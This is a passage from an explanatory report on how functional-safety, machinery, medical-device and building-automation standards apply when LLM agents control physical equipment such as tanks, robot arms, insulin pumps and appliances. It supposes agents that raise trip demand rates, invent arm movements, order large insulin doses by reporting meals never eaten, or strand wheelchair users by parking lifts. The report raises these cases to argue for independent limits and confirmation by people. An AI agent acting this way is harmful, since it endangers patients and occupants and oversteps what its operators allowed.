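The assessors check samples of the main documents and question the people responsible. One item on a typical checklist is whether the system's outputs stay in the safe state until someone resets them. An assessment usually takes one or two people a few days to prepare and another day or two on site. That is enough time to find a missing analysis or an unsuitable method, but the assessors rely heavily on the hazard list from the plant's own team. If nobody in the HAZOP considered the agent, the assessors may not notice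 the omission during a short visit.

Validation tests the installed equipment. On the tank, engineers could bypass the ordinary level limit, fill the tank under supervision and confirm that the second valve closes at 3.96 m within 2 seconds. After start-up, technicians repeat the test at fixed intervals, record every failure and recalculate the reliability from the plant's own data. If the reliability is lower than the SIL requires, they test more often or replace the equipment. This phase can last 30 years or more, far longer than any LLM is likely to stay in service.

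### Management of change

Before anyone alters a protective system, a team must look for reasons the change should not go ahead. Lundteigen's examples of such changes include new firmware, a different sensor, a changed trip setting and a longer test interval. Even a small change can require the team to return to an earlier phase. For instance, a new level gauge with a different measuring range may mean repeating part of the hazard analysis.

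This procedure covers only changes to the protective system, which does not include the agent. Marszal of Kenexis pointed out that people can change ordinary controls without formal review. If the developer updates the model and the agent begins to overfill the tank every week, the demand rate in the safety specification will be wrong, even though nobody at the plant has changed anything.

OSHA's rule is broader, covering changes to a process's technology, equipment and procedures, except replacements in kind. An owner would struggle to argue that a new model with untested behaviour is a replacement in kind. Where OSHA's rule doesn't apply, the owner can get a similar result by listing the model version, the agent's tools and its permitted commands among the assumptions in the safety specification, so that a change to any of them triggers a review. This works only if the developer announces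 updates and lets customers stay on a fixed version. If the developer does neither, the protection has to be good enough for any demand rate.

### AI inside the protection and AI outside it

Safety engineers have had to decide before whether to trust an unfamiliar technology. Until the 1980s, they built protective logic from relays. When programmable logic controllers (PLCs) arrived, many engineers objected that software was harder to understand and verify, that its faults could stay hidden for years, and that people could change it too easily. The first edition of IEC 61508, which set out how to use programmable equipment safely, appeared in 1998.

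Many of the same objections now apply to AI. According to Lundteigen, the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions, and AI has trouble meeting some of its requirements. Training data takes the place of an explicit specification, so there is little to check the system against. Reviewers cannot read a trained model as they would ordinary code, and its behaviour may be unpredictable in situations the training data did not cover.

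ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is the first joint ISO and IEC report on AI and functional safety. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and as a tool for designing safety functions. *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the same text, includes an example classification with levels of AI use from A to D.

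| Level | Where the AI is | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A | In the safety system | A neural network decides when to close the second valve, or diagnoses a worn switch |
| B | Only in the tools used to develop the safety system | A model helps to write the valve's logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An agent's filling changes how often the switch must act |
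| D | Outside, with enough segregation and control of its behaviour to have no effect | An agent whose commands cannot affect the protection |

The classification also has three technology classes. Engineers can develop class I technology entirely under existing safety standards. Class II technology requires additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards, and no known methods are sufficient for class III. According to the report, deep-learning models are likely to be in class II or III. An LLM that chooses its own actions seems to belong in class III.

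The report identifies no adequate set of methods for class III technology at levels A to C. At level D, engineers can apply existing safety principles to any class of technology, and the AI may even continue learning while in use.

An agent that fills the tank appears to be level C, because the report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. To argue for level D instead, the designer would need to show that the protection is adequate at any demand rate, that the agent cannot alter it, and that the device locks before repeated trips wear out the valve. An assessor might still object, since the report does not specify how much segregation is enough.

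The report also describes how a conventional supervisor can keep an AI controller within a safe envelope. For equipment that responds slowly, it suggests barrier functions, the method used to set the tank's changing flow limit.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The latest published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists the document as in development. Part 3, on software, is at the same stage. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

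The new edition defines software technology classes and refers to TR 5469 for details. According to the scope of the 2025 draft of Part 1, given in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard covers class I software. It covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, which develops TR 5469 further. It does not cover class III software, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The draft scope of Part 3, given in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, mentions classes II and III without stating how the standard applies to them.

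TS 22440, which has three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples, was still in preparation at its latest recorded stage. The comment period for a committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record, and Lundteigen described the work as in progress in July. The new edition of IEC 61508 could therefore appear before the specification that makers need for class II software.

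Other changes may matter more for an agent that stays outside the safety system. Part 1 introduces independence requirements for those who check functional safety. IEC (2026) lists new requirements in Part 3 for regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change to confirm that everything still works.

Process plants will not be affected immediately, because their standard, IEC 61511, is separate, and the set that IEC (2026) sells still contains its 2016 edition with the 2017 amendment.

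### What EU machinery law requires

From 20 January 2027, machines sold in the EU must meet the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. Its provisions on the safety and reliability of control systems include these:

- The control system must withstand the expected operating stresses and outside influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard.
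- Hardware and software faults, errors in the control logic and foreseeable human errors must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.
- The machine must log interventions and versions of safety software, and the log must remain available for five years after each upload.

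Another provision states that connecting a device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. An agent's computer is such a device, so a maker who offers a network connection can't rely on the software at the other end to behave well.

Further rules apply to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year.

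The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A system that keeps learning on the factory floor clearly qualifies. An LLM whose weights are fixed after training is a less clear case, because its behavior may still change with its instructions and stored notes. A cautious manufacturer would assume that it qualifies.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* makes third-party assessment compulsory for six categories of product. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the requirement applies only to the built-in system. The assessment must be done by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. This body can examine a sample design, verify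 each unit or approve the maker's whole quality system.

Both AI categories apply only where machine learning ensures a safety function. An ordinary robot arm with conventional safety functions is not on the list, even if an agent controls its movements, so the maker can still assess the arm and declare conformity itself. That could change if software supplied with the agent performed a safety function, because software can be a safety component under the regulation. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that even a file limiting an arm's speed and angles might qualify.

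Users can also acquire a manufacturer's duties. A company counts as the manufacturer if it builds a machine for its own use or makes a "substantial modification" to one. The modification can be digital, but it qualifies only if the original maker did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices whose installation involves altering the existing safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. Connecting an agent to an arm would not normally qualify if the existing protection is adequate. The connection probably would qualify if the agent made the arm's movements so varied that the owner had to add a light curtain and reprogram the safety controller.

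The regulation exempts laboratory machinery only if it is specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. This could cover a rig that a research group builds for one experiment, but a standard robot arm does not qualify just because a laboratory bought it.

### How the amended AI Act treats machinery

The EU's AI Act originally placed machinery in Section A of its Annex I, so if a machine's AI safety component needed third-party assessment, its maker would have had to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI as well as machinery law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July.

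The amendment moves machinery to Section B. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that fewer AI Act obligations then apply. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, interprets the move as exempting machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI. In principle, the maker no longer needs a separate conformity assessment under the Act. The amendment's rationale is that machinery needs a sector-specific approach and simpler rules.

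This makes the Machinery Regulation the main source of requirements for AI in machines. The July act also amends that regulation, so makers should work from the latest version. They have little detailed guidance for now. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to assess risks even before harmonised standards are available, using current technical standards and taking account of the state of science and technology.

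### The CISA guidance

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies gives plant owners more practical advice and explicitly covers LLMs and agents. It imposes no requirements, and the agencies describe any action taken under it as voluntary.

Under reliability in its table of risks, the guidance states that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions." The agencies' reason is that AI may not be dependable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" in the guidance means functional safety, so the statement rules out using an LLM as the tank's overflow trip, but not using an agent to fill the tank while a float switch provides the protection.

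The recommendation for the agent that fills the tank is milder. Owners should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. If a person had to approve every setpoint and the agent made hundreds of changes a day, the person would soon approve them out of habit, much as the Therac-25 operators learned to clear pauses with one key. It seems more useful to let the agent act freely inside the enforced limits and to require approval for anything unusual, such as a new type of task. Where AI actively updates the control logic itself, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person steps in.

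According to the fail-safe section, adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the plant to fail. Owners should add these to their existing safety procedures and incident plans, and prepare for attacks on the AI system. The AI should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. The section does not specify how quickly the plant must return to conventional control or how reliable the fallback must be, so an engineer still needs the calculations in IEC 61511 or ISO 13849.

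The agencies advise owners to test the AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems with real hardware, before connecting it to the live plant. They also want contracts to require vendors to explain what AI their products contain and to let the operator switch it off. Vendors should tell their customers if they find signs that their AI can act inappropriately.

The agencies note that current AI standards are mostly for office and business computing, that auditors may find AI decisions hard to trace, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure.

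### What a certificate covers when an agent sends ordinary commands

Suppose an agent may ask a robot arm to move between positions and a tank's controller to fill the tank to a chosen level, but cannot access any safety settings. None of the standards above requires a certificate for this agent, because it performs no safety function. The equipment around it may come with several documents.

| Document | What it confirms | What it leaves open |
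|---|---|---|
| SIL certificate for a component | The component can be used in a safety function up to the stated SIL, if the user follows its safety manual | Whether this plant chose the right function and installed it correctly |
| Maker's declaration for a machine | By the maker's account, the machine meets the legal requirements for its intended use and foreseeable misuse | Whether control by an agent is within that use |
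| Independent assessment of a plant | The plant followed the required process up to that date | Whether its assumptions hold after the agent changes |

No document in the table is evidence that the agent makes good decisions. The protection should work without such evidence, but the owner has to check whether the agent invalidates an assumption behind the certificate. The assumptions most likely to be affected are those about the demand rate, the list of hazards and the intended use.

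The intended use is the easiest to overlook. If the arm's instructions assume that an engineer will program and test each movement before people come near, an agent that invents movements as it works is outside the intended use. The arm would still stop at its certified speed and force limits. But the maker's risk assessment may not cover an arm reaching across a bench where somebody has just put down an open flask, and the owner would need a new assessment before allowing that.

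## What does certification require for medical devices?

Industrial standards place few requirements on an ordinary controller as long as separate equipment can prevent serious harm. That separation is harder to achieve in medicine. A float switch can detect a nearly full tank, but an insulin pump cannot by itself detect that a dose is too large for its wearer. Regulators therefore examine the software that chooses a treatment as well as the machine that delivers it, and they often want evidence from patients.

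### The general standards

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, sets out a process but lets the maker decide how much risk is acceptable. The maker lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks that are too high and checks that each measure works. It then weighs the remaining risk against the medical benefit, because a patient who needs insulin may be safer with an imperfect pump than without one. After the device goes on sale, the maker keeps collecting reports on it.

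IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment, covers basic safety and essential performance. Basic safety means freedom from direct physical hazards such as electric shock and burns. Essential performance is any clinical function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. For an insulin pump, that includes delivering roughly the right dose.

The equipment must also stay safe under a single fault, such as the failure of one protective measure. A maker may rely on one measure only if its chance of failure is negligible. Otherwise, the first fault must be detected before a second measure fails, or the second failure must be very unlikely during the equipment's life. The same problem arose with the storage tank's two float switches, but this standard does not use safety integrity levels.

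IEC 62304 classifies software by the worst harm its failure could cause. Class A software cannot cause injury, class B can cause minor injury, and class C can cause serious injury or death. A higher class requires more detailed design records and testing. The manufacturer must assume the software will fail, but may consider protection outside the software when choosing the class. An independent hardware limit can therefore reduce the work needed on the software.

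The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Tandem Mobi, an insulin pump, lists all three standards and others on alarms, usability and home use.

### When the patient is part of the loop

Some devices adjust treatment based on measurements of the patient. For example, a ventilator may change the oxygen supply as blood oxygen changes. IEC 60601-1-10 covers these physiologic closed-loop systems, and the FDA's nonbinding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that makers follow it.

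A patient is much harder to predict than a tank, because the same dose affects different people differently and its effect on one person can change with a meal, an illness or another drug. An automatic system that controls blood pressure and one that controls the depth of anaesthesia can also interfere with each other. The FDA wants manufacturers to test the worst foreseeable combinations, using simulated patients, real hardware, animals or people as appropriate.

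The guidance recommends limits on the dose, how fast it changes and the total delivered, including any amount the body has not yet responded to. For example, an anaesthesia machine should never supply gas with less than 21% oxygen.

Evidence for a treatment rule may also depend on how often the rule is applied. FDA gives the example of a clinical study in which staff adjusted an infusion once an hour from a fixed table. A machine that applies the same table more often needs its own justification. An agent that followed a hospital's written protocol more often than staff do would also need its own justification.

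Automation that works well can also hide a patient's decline from staff. If a device keeps increasing a drug dose to hold blood pressure steady, the blood pressure alarm may never sound. FDA therefore recommends showing the current and past dose. It also warns that users may trust the automation too much or lose the skill to take over, so any fallback that relies on a person must allow for their reaction time.

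### Separate authorisation for sensor, pump and software

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too much can cause severe hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person needs someone else's help, and too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and software that calculates the doses.

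Until 2019, FDA either cleared an insulin pump alone or approved it as part of one fixed system. In June 2018, for example, it approved Tandem's t:slim X2 pump and Basal-IQ software as one system, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)*. Three newer device categories let makers combine separately authorised parts.

| Part | Section of the US Code of Federal Regulations | First product | Authorised |
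|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 21 CFR 862.1355 | Dexcom G6 | March 2018 |
| Pump that accepts an outside controller | 21 CFR 880.5730 | t:slim X2 | February 2019 |
| Dosing controller | 21 CFR 862.1356 | Control-IQ | December 2019 |

US law puts every new type of device in class III, the strictest class, until FDA decides otherwise. FDA moved these three types to class II and wrote requirements specific to each, called "special controls". Later makers can use the 510(k) route by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but they must still meet the special controls.

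### What the sensor must prove

FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets numerical limits on accuracy. The maker compares the sensor with laboratory blood tests in a clinical study. It must show with 95% confidence that the share of accurate readings in adults exceeds these figures:

| Sensor reading | Share close to the blood value | Share without a very large error |
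|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 85% within 15 mg/dL | 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 70% within 15% | 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 80% within 15% | 99% within 40% |

The study must contain no sensor reading below 70 mg/dL when blood glucose is above 180 mg/dL, and none above 180 when blood glucose is below 70. The rule also limits how often the sensor may show glucose rising when it is falling quickly, or falling when it is rising quickly. Gaps in the data must not prevent connected devices from working as intended.

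These limits still allow serious errors. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so if all of them were between 70 and 180, nearly three a day could be wrong by more than 40%. But makers of dosing software can know in advance how inaccurate an authorised sensor may be, and design for it.

### What the pump must prove

FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) sets no accuracy threshold for the pump. The maker writes its own specification, tests the pump across its full range of doses and conditions, and publishes the results. Tandem tested 32 Mobi pumps, half of them aged to simulate at least four years of use. At 0.1 units of insulin an hour, the pumps delivered between 0.07 and 0.18 units in one hour. At 15 units an hour, they delivered between 174.2 and 181.4 units in 12 hours, close to the intended 180.

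The pump must also detect hazards such as a blocked tube. The FDA reports that the Mobi took up to two hours to detect a blockage when delivering 2 units an hour, and up to 36 hours at 0.1 units an hour. In both cases, the patient had missed about 4 units by then. Until the alarm sounds, the dosing software may count insulin as delivered when the patient never received it.

The remaining requirements are close to what any device needs before it accepts commands from outside:

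- **Secure communication.** The pump must authenticate the devices it pairs with and exchange data with them securely, accurately and reliably.
- **Shared state.** It must share information that a controller needs, such as its battery level, remaining insulin and errors.
- **Invalid data.** It must continue to operate safely when it receives data outside the specified limits.
- **Lost connection.** It must maintain safe treatment when the connection fails and when it returns, for example by going back to a preset rate. Tests must cover commands, blockages and malfunctions that occur during the interruption.
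- **Logging.** It must record every delivery, command, confirmation, malfunction, alarm and change in connection, so that investigators can work out which part caused a dosing error.

The maker also needs a procedure for sharing the interface specification with other companies and checking that they have implemented it correctly. *t:slim X2 insulin pump with interoperable technology*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of FDA's decision on the first interoperable pump, shows that Tandem's hazard analysis covered incompatible devices trying to send commands.

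The rule does not require the pump to check whether a dose is suitable for the patient. The Mobi accepts single doses of up to 25 units. The first version of Control-IQ was for people who needed at least 10 units a day, so for someone at that minimum, 25 units would be two and a half days' insulin. That dose could be fatal, yet it is within the pump's range. A lower personal maximum would help, but the pump would still depend on the controller to choose a suitable dose.

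### What the dosing software must prove

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data on the dosing software. The data must represent the intended patients and cover each type of insulin, unless the maker can justify leaving one out. FDA can also require a study after the product goes on sale to look for rare harms.

The maker must specify which devices may host the software, how accurate the sensor must be and how well the pump must perform. The labelling must list the compatible devices. The companies must also agree in advance who will investigate complaints and report injuries, because a patient may not be able to tell which part failed.

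The software may read only sensors and command only pumps that FDA has cleared in the matching categories, unless the agency accepts an alternative. The pump rule does not list permitted controllers, but software intended to set insulin doses is itself a medical device under US law, so a company needs authorisation to sell it. According to Innolitics, the t:slim X2 pump acts on commands from "authorized" controllers.

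### One dose, with and without a connection

Components that are authorised separately can share hardware. Control-IQ runs on Tandem's pump. Medtronic's SmartGuard, which the FDA cleared in February 2026, is part of the pump's firmware, according to Innolitics. Running the algorithm on the pump avoids one wireless link, so the connection most likely to fail is the one from the sensor.

Suppose a patient is using the Omnipod 5 system and the sensor reads 190 mg/dL.

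1. The sensor sends the reading to the pump by Bluetooth.
2. The dosing software, called SmartAdjust, predicts where glucose is heading and compares the result with the patient's target.
3. It calculates the insulin for the next five minutes and commands the pump to deliver it.
4. The pump delivers the dose and confirms it, and the system logs both the command and the delivery.
5. Five minutes later, the software calculates again from the latest reading.

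Insulin takes time to act and nobody can remove it afterwards, so the software has to allow for earlier doses. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, 2 units have yet to act, and glucose must stay above 70. Ignoring food and exercise,

largest safe dose = (190 − 70) / 40 − 2 = 1 unit

If the sensor reads 15% too high, the true glucose is about 165 and the largest safe dose is only 0.4 units. If it reads 40% too high, the true glucose is about 136, and the insulin already in the body will bring it down to 56 without another dose. Real dosing software makes more elaborate predictions, but it depends on the sensor in the same way.

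According to FDA's decision summary for SmartAdjust, after 20 minutes without sensor data the software delivers no more than the basal insulin, the patient's preset background dose. Stopping insulin altogether would eventually make the patient ill, so the system has to keep operating through the fault (fail-operational). Once a valid reading shows that the cause has gone, full automatic dosing resumes without a manual reset.

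Under the rule, the maker chooses the fallback. The iLet system has a different one, which Innolitics describes as a "BG-Run mode" for temporary operation without the sensor signal.

### Evidence from patients

The evidence for Control-IQ came from a randomised trial in 168 people aged 14 to 71. For six months, 112 of them used the automatic system and 56 used a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology*, which also reproduces an FDA decision, reports that the automatic group spent 71% of the time with glucose in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, against 59% for the other group, a difference of almost three hours a day. There was one case of ketoacidosis in the automatic group, after a failure in the tubing that delivers insulin, and no severe hypoglycaemia.

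SmartAdjust's trial had a weaker design because it had no comparison group. All 240 participants continued their usual treatment for two weeks and then used the system for 13 weeks. Average time in range rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in children, and from 64.7% to 73.9% in adolescents and adults. Part of the improvement could have come from the training and attention participants received. Three people had severe hypoglycaemia, which the investigators did not attribute to the system, and one had ketoacidosis that was possibly related to it.

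Both trials provide good evidence of benefit but much weaker evidence about rare harms. The automatic group in the Control-IQ trial had no severe hypoglycaemia in 56 patient-years, which by the 3/n rule shows only that the rate is probably below one event per 19 patient-years. The FDA acknowledged the same problem with SmartAdjust and said it would order a further study after the product went on sale.

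Insulet, the maker of Omnipod, introduced its system to patients in stages, an approach that could also be useful for agents. Before the main trial, 36 people tried the system for two weeks. The first 16 spent two days under supervision in a hotel or rented house before going home, and the other 20 started only after that stage was complete. Staff received remote alerts throughout.

### What recalls show about connected devices

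When the FDA authorised Control-IQ, it warned, according to MobiHealthNews, that wrong calculations, lost communication and security flaws could still cause harm. Several later recalls involved parts of the system other than the dosing calculation.

In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. By mid-April, 224 injuries and no deaths had been reported. This could happen without any wrong dosing command. A device controlled by an agent should therefore limit how often the agent can contact it and reserve enough power for its essential functions.

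A 2023 recall concerned the Android app for Omnipod 5, which could drop a decimal point typed as the first character. A patient who entered ".5" could get 5 units. Since 5 units is a normal dose for many people, a fixed dose range in the pump would not catch the error.

Sensors can fail too. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low readings, and said it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths that might be linked to the problem. A low reading can lead a patient, or dosing software, to withhold insulin the patient needs. Better dosing software cannot correct for a false reading without another source of information about the patient's glucose.

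### Changing an authorised device

Even small changes can require a new submission. In 2025, FDA reviewed the t:slim X2 insulin pump again because Tandem wanted to add one more brand of insulin to the label. The review took 194 days, according to the database entry *K250792 t:slim X2 insulin pump with interoperable technology*. FDA has reviewed new versions of dosing software faster. Its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record for Control-IQ+ shows that it received the submission on 10 February 2026 and cleared it 73 days later, on 24 April. It had cleared an earlier Control-IQ+ submission in May 2025.

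Since December 2022, US law has allowed device makers to seek advance authorisation for planned changes through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what risks they could create. If FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, but other significant changes still need one. Under FDA's final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, the changes should be specific and keep the device within its intended use.

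Such a plan could suit a narrow model that predicts glucose. The maker could retrain the model on new data and release it only if it passed a fixed set of accuracy tests. A plan for a general-purpose LLM is much harder to write, because the company that builds a product on it usually cannot predict what the next version will do differently. The FDA already recommends that makers of closed-loop devices have a process for detecting changes in third-party components.

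The FDA's position on AI in closed-loop devices remains incomplete. In its 2023 guidance, the FDA asks makers to describe the model, its training and its test data, but says the guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning. The agency advises makers to discuss their designs with it individually. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on the development, testing and post-release monitoring of AI-enabled devices in general.

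### The same system under EU law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems in class III, its highest class. Rule 22 applies this class to devices that treat a patient and include a diagnostic function that significantly determines the treatment, such as closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators. Software that drives a device or influences its use belongs to the same class as the device.

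A notified body, the kind of independent organisation that also assesses some machinery, must review the technical file for each class III device. For lower classes, it may review only a sample of the files. Makers of class III devices must also carry out clinical investigations, with some exceptions.

US class II and EU class III differ less than their labels suggest, because the US special controls for dosing software also require clinical data. The two systems differ more in how they regulate combinations of connected devices. EU law requires the whole combination to be safe, but it has no equivalent of the three US categories, which include a published accuracy standard for the sensor. A company that wants to add another maker's sensor therefore has less of a ready-made specification to follow in the EU.

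### Could an agent use the pump rules?

The pump rules are a good pattern for connecting an agent to a device because their requirements for pairing, invalid data, lost connections and logging do not depend on how the controller makes decisions.

The pump requirements are a poor template for protecting against bad decisions, because the pump will deliver a dangerous dose if the dose is within range and the command comes from an authorised controller. The system is acceptable because FDA has examined the controller, its clinical results and the particular devices it works with. Comparable evidence would be hard to provide for an LLM agent that can improvise and whose developer may change it at any time.

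A pump could protect patients better by calculating its own limit on active insulin, as in the example above, and blocking any dose that would exceed it. But it would need data on how the patient responds to insulin and, to be independent of the controller, a separate glucose sensor. The sensor would add cost and be another device for the patient to wear.

A more practical design would keep the certified dosing software and let the agent change only its glucose target. Omnipod 5 accepts targets from 110 to 150 mg/dL. In Insulet's early trial, 18 adolescents and adults spent about three days at each of several settings. Average time in range was 75.1% with a target of 130 and 63.7% with a target of 150, while the median time below 54 mg/dL was 0.0% at both. A poorly chosen target within the allowed range would probably worsen treatment without causing immediate danger, although three days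 is too short to reveal rare harms.

Software that chose a patient's target would probably still count as a medical device. It would also need very limited access to the system's other controls. Control-IQ, for example, relies on the user to request insulin for meals through a built-in calculator. An agent with access to the calculator could order a large dose by reporting a meal the patient never ate, so the patient should have to confirm each meal dose on the pump.

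## What does certification require in building automation?

The software that runs a building usually needs no authorisation before its maker can sell it, unlike insulin dosing software in the United States. Inspectors and test laboratories approve the parts of a building separately, each under its own rules. The building management system, which coordinates the heating, ventilation and lighting, often has no safety certificate, yet it is the most likely place to connect an agent.

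The California State Fire Marshal's *Listing category applicable standard* (2022) divides products into very narrow categories, with separate entries for fire-rated door frames, electric locks and fusible links (metal pieces that melt in a fire to release a door or damper).

| Part of the building | Typical rules | What should stay out of the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke control | UL 864 (US) | Life-safety commands and the firefighters' panel |
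| Boilers | ASME CSD-1 (US) | The temperature limit and its reset |
| Lifts | ASME A17.1 (US), EN 81-20 (Europe) | The safety circuit |
| Electronic controls | IEC 60730 | Functions that prevent fire, shock, injury or explosion |
| Household appliances | IEC 60335 | Cut-outs and the appliance's own controls |
| Management system | Often none for functional safety | Its access rights and command priorities |

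This works well for hazards that one piece of equipment can prevent by itself, but less well for hazards that come from combining equipment. A powerful extractor fan can pull exhaust gases from some boilers back into the room, even if the fan and the boiler are both certified. Someone has to check the two together, and check again if an agent starts running the fan in a new way.

### Boilers and lifts

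Like the household hot-water tank, a commercial boiler has an ordinary control and a separate limit that cuts off the fuel. The management system can usually change the control's setpoint. ASME CSD-1, a US code for automatically fired boilers, requires a limit that stays tripped until someone resets it by hand. An agent may therefore choose the water temperature, but the owner should never connect the reset to the network.

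A lift's safety circuit is a chain of switches on the door locks, the overspeed device and the ends of the shaft. If any switch opens, the motor loses power and a spring applies the brake. The computer that assigns calls to lifts cannot close those switches. Some newer lifts use programmable electronics for part of the chain, and the European standard requires those electronics to meet a safety integrity level (SIL).

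An agent that only assigns lifts to calls can still cause harm. If it parks every lift on the top floor to save energy, a wheelchair user may be stranded on the ground floor, and the safety circuit will not respond because a parked lift is in its safe state.

### Three classes of control function

IEC 60730 covers automatic electrical controls, from thermostats to burner controls. It sorts their functions into three classes, which the testing company Intertek (2026) describes as follows. The last column gives typical examples.

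| Class | Role of the function | Faults it must tolerate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safety does not rely on it | No functional safety evaluation | Room thermostat |
| B | Prevents fire, electric shock or injury | One | Electronic cut-out on a water heater |
| C | Prevents special hazards such as explosion | One, then a second | Control that closes the gas valve when a flame goes out |

For classes B and C, the maker analyses what happens when each component fails, and the laboratory introduces faults to check the analysis. The laboratory also tests whether electrical interference can disable the function. If the function uses firmware, the laboratory reviews how the maker wrote, tested and versioned the code. A class C design typically needs two channels, or one channel with independent monitoring.

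Intertek points out that IEC 60730-1 does not explicitly require a risk assessment, so the class depends on whether someone has recognised that safety relies on the function. A room thermostat is reasonably class A in an office, where people can open a window or leave. In a care home, where a resident may be unable to do either, the owner should not rely on the same thermostat to prevent overheating.

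The certificate also may not cover the signals a control sends. According to GlobalSpec's summary of the European edition, the standard does not address the integrity of signals sent to network devices unless the assessors evaluated those signals as part of the control system. An agent that receives "valve closed" from a certified burner control therefore should not assume the message is as reliable as the valve.

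### Appliances that start while nobody is watching

IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), an amendment to IEC 60335-1, defines remote operation as control by a command that can be initiated out of sight of the appliance. That includes an agent's command. The amendment sets three main requirements:

- The appliance must have a visible, accessible stop switch, unless it can run continuously, automatically or remotely without creating a hazard.
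- The user must set how long it will run before it starts, unless it switches off at the end of a cycle or can safely run continuously.
- Controls on the appliance take priority over remote ones.

An oven needs a set running time, while a washing machine stops at the end of its cycle. IEC lists storage water heaters among the appliances that can run continuously without a hazard, which makes sense only while their thermostats and cut-outs work.

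The 2020 edition added cybersecurity requirements for appliances controlled over public networks. These requirements are meant to prevent unauthorised access and the effects of transmission failures (IEC, 2020), and they require cryptography, according to the testing company UL Solutions.

Some rules also require a person to be at the appliance shortly before it starts. EESS's *Washing machines with front opening door* (2026), a bulletin from Australia's electrical safety regulators, requires the user to close the door and select remote mode by hand. The door must then lock, and the machine must not start unless the remote command arrives within 60 seconds. An agent therefore could not delay the wash until 3 a.m. to use cheap electricity.

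### What home platforms allow

Home Connect, a platform for household appliances, sorts its products into four safety levels. According to its page *Remote Start*, coffee machines, fridges and hoods are at the least strict level, where remote start works as soon as the user has paired the appliance. Other appliances need someone to press a button on them first. Another version of the page, *Remote start*, explains that a child may have got past the safety lock or a pet may be trapped inside.

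Ovens often have similar restrictions. According to an LG manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Remote Start*, the user must turn the oven's knob to "Remote Start" within 30 seconds of closing the door and must not put food in the oven before or during remote operation, so the feature is for preheating an empty oven. Some ranges leave remote operation enabled when someone opens the door. Their instructions must include an extra statement, according to Intertek's summary of changes to UL 858, the US standard for electric ranges.

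The instructions for one Gaggenau cooking appliance rule out any external timer or remote control. An agent could still operate the appliance through a smart plug or a robot hand, but the owner would then be using it outside its intended use.

For locks, the main concern is who is giving the command. Amazon's and Google's voice assistants have long been able to require a PIN before unlocking a door, and Apple's Siri normally requires the user to unlock the phone first. Matter, a standard that lets home devices work with several platforms, includes a lock setting that requires a PIN with remote commands.

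A PIN is weaker protection against an agent than a button on the oven. If the householder gives the agent the PIN so that it can let in a delivery driver, a correct PIN no longer shows that the householder approved a particular request. A button on the appliance requires someone to be there, though it does not show that they checked inside. For a lock, confirming each unlocking on the householder's phone would be better than a PIN, provided the agent cannot operate the phone.

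### Smoke control on shared fans

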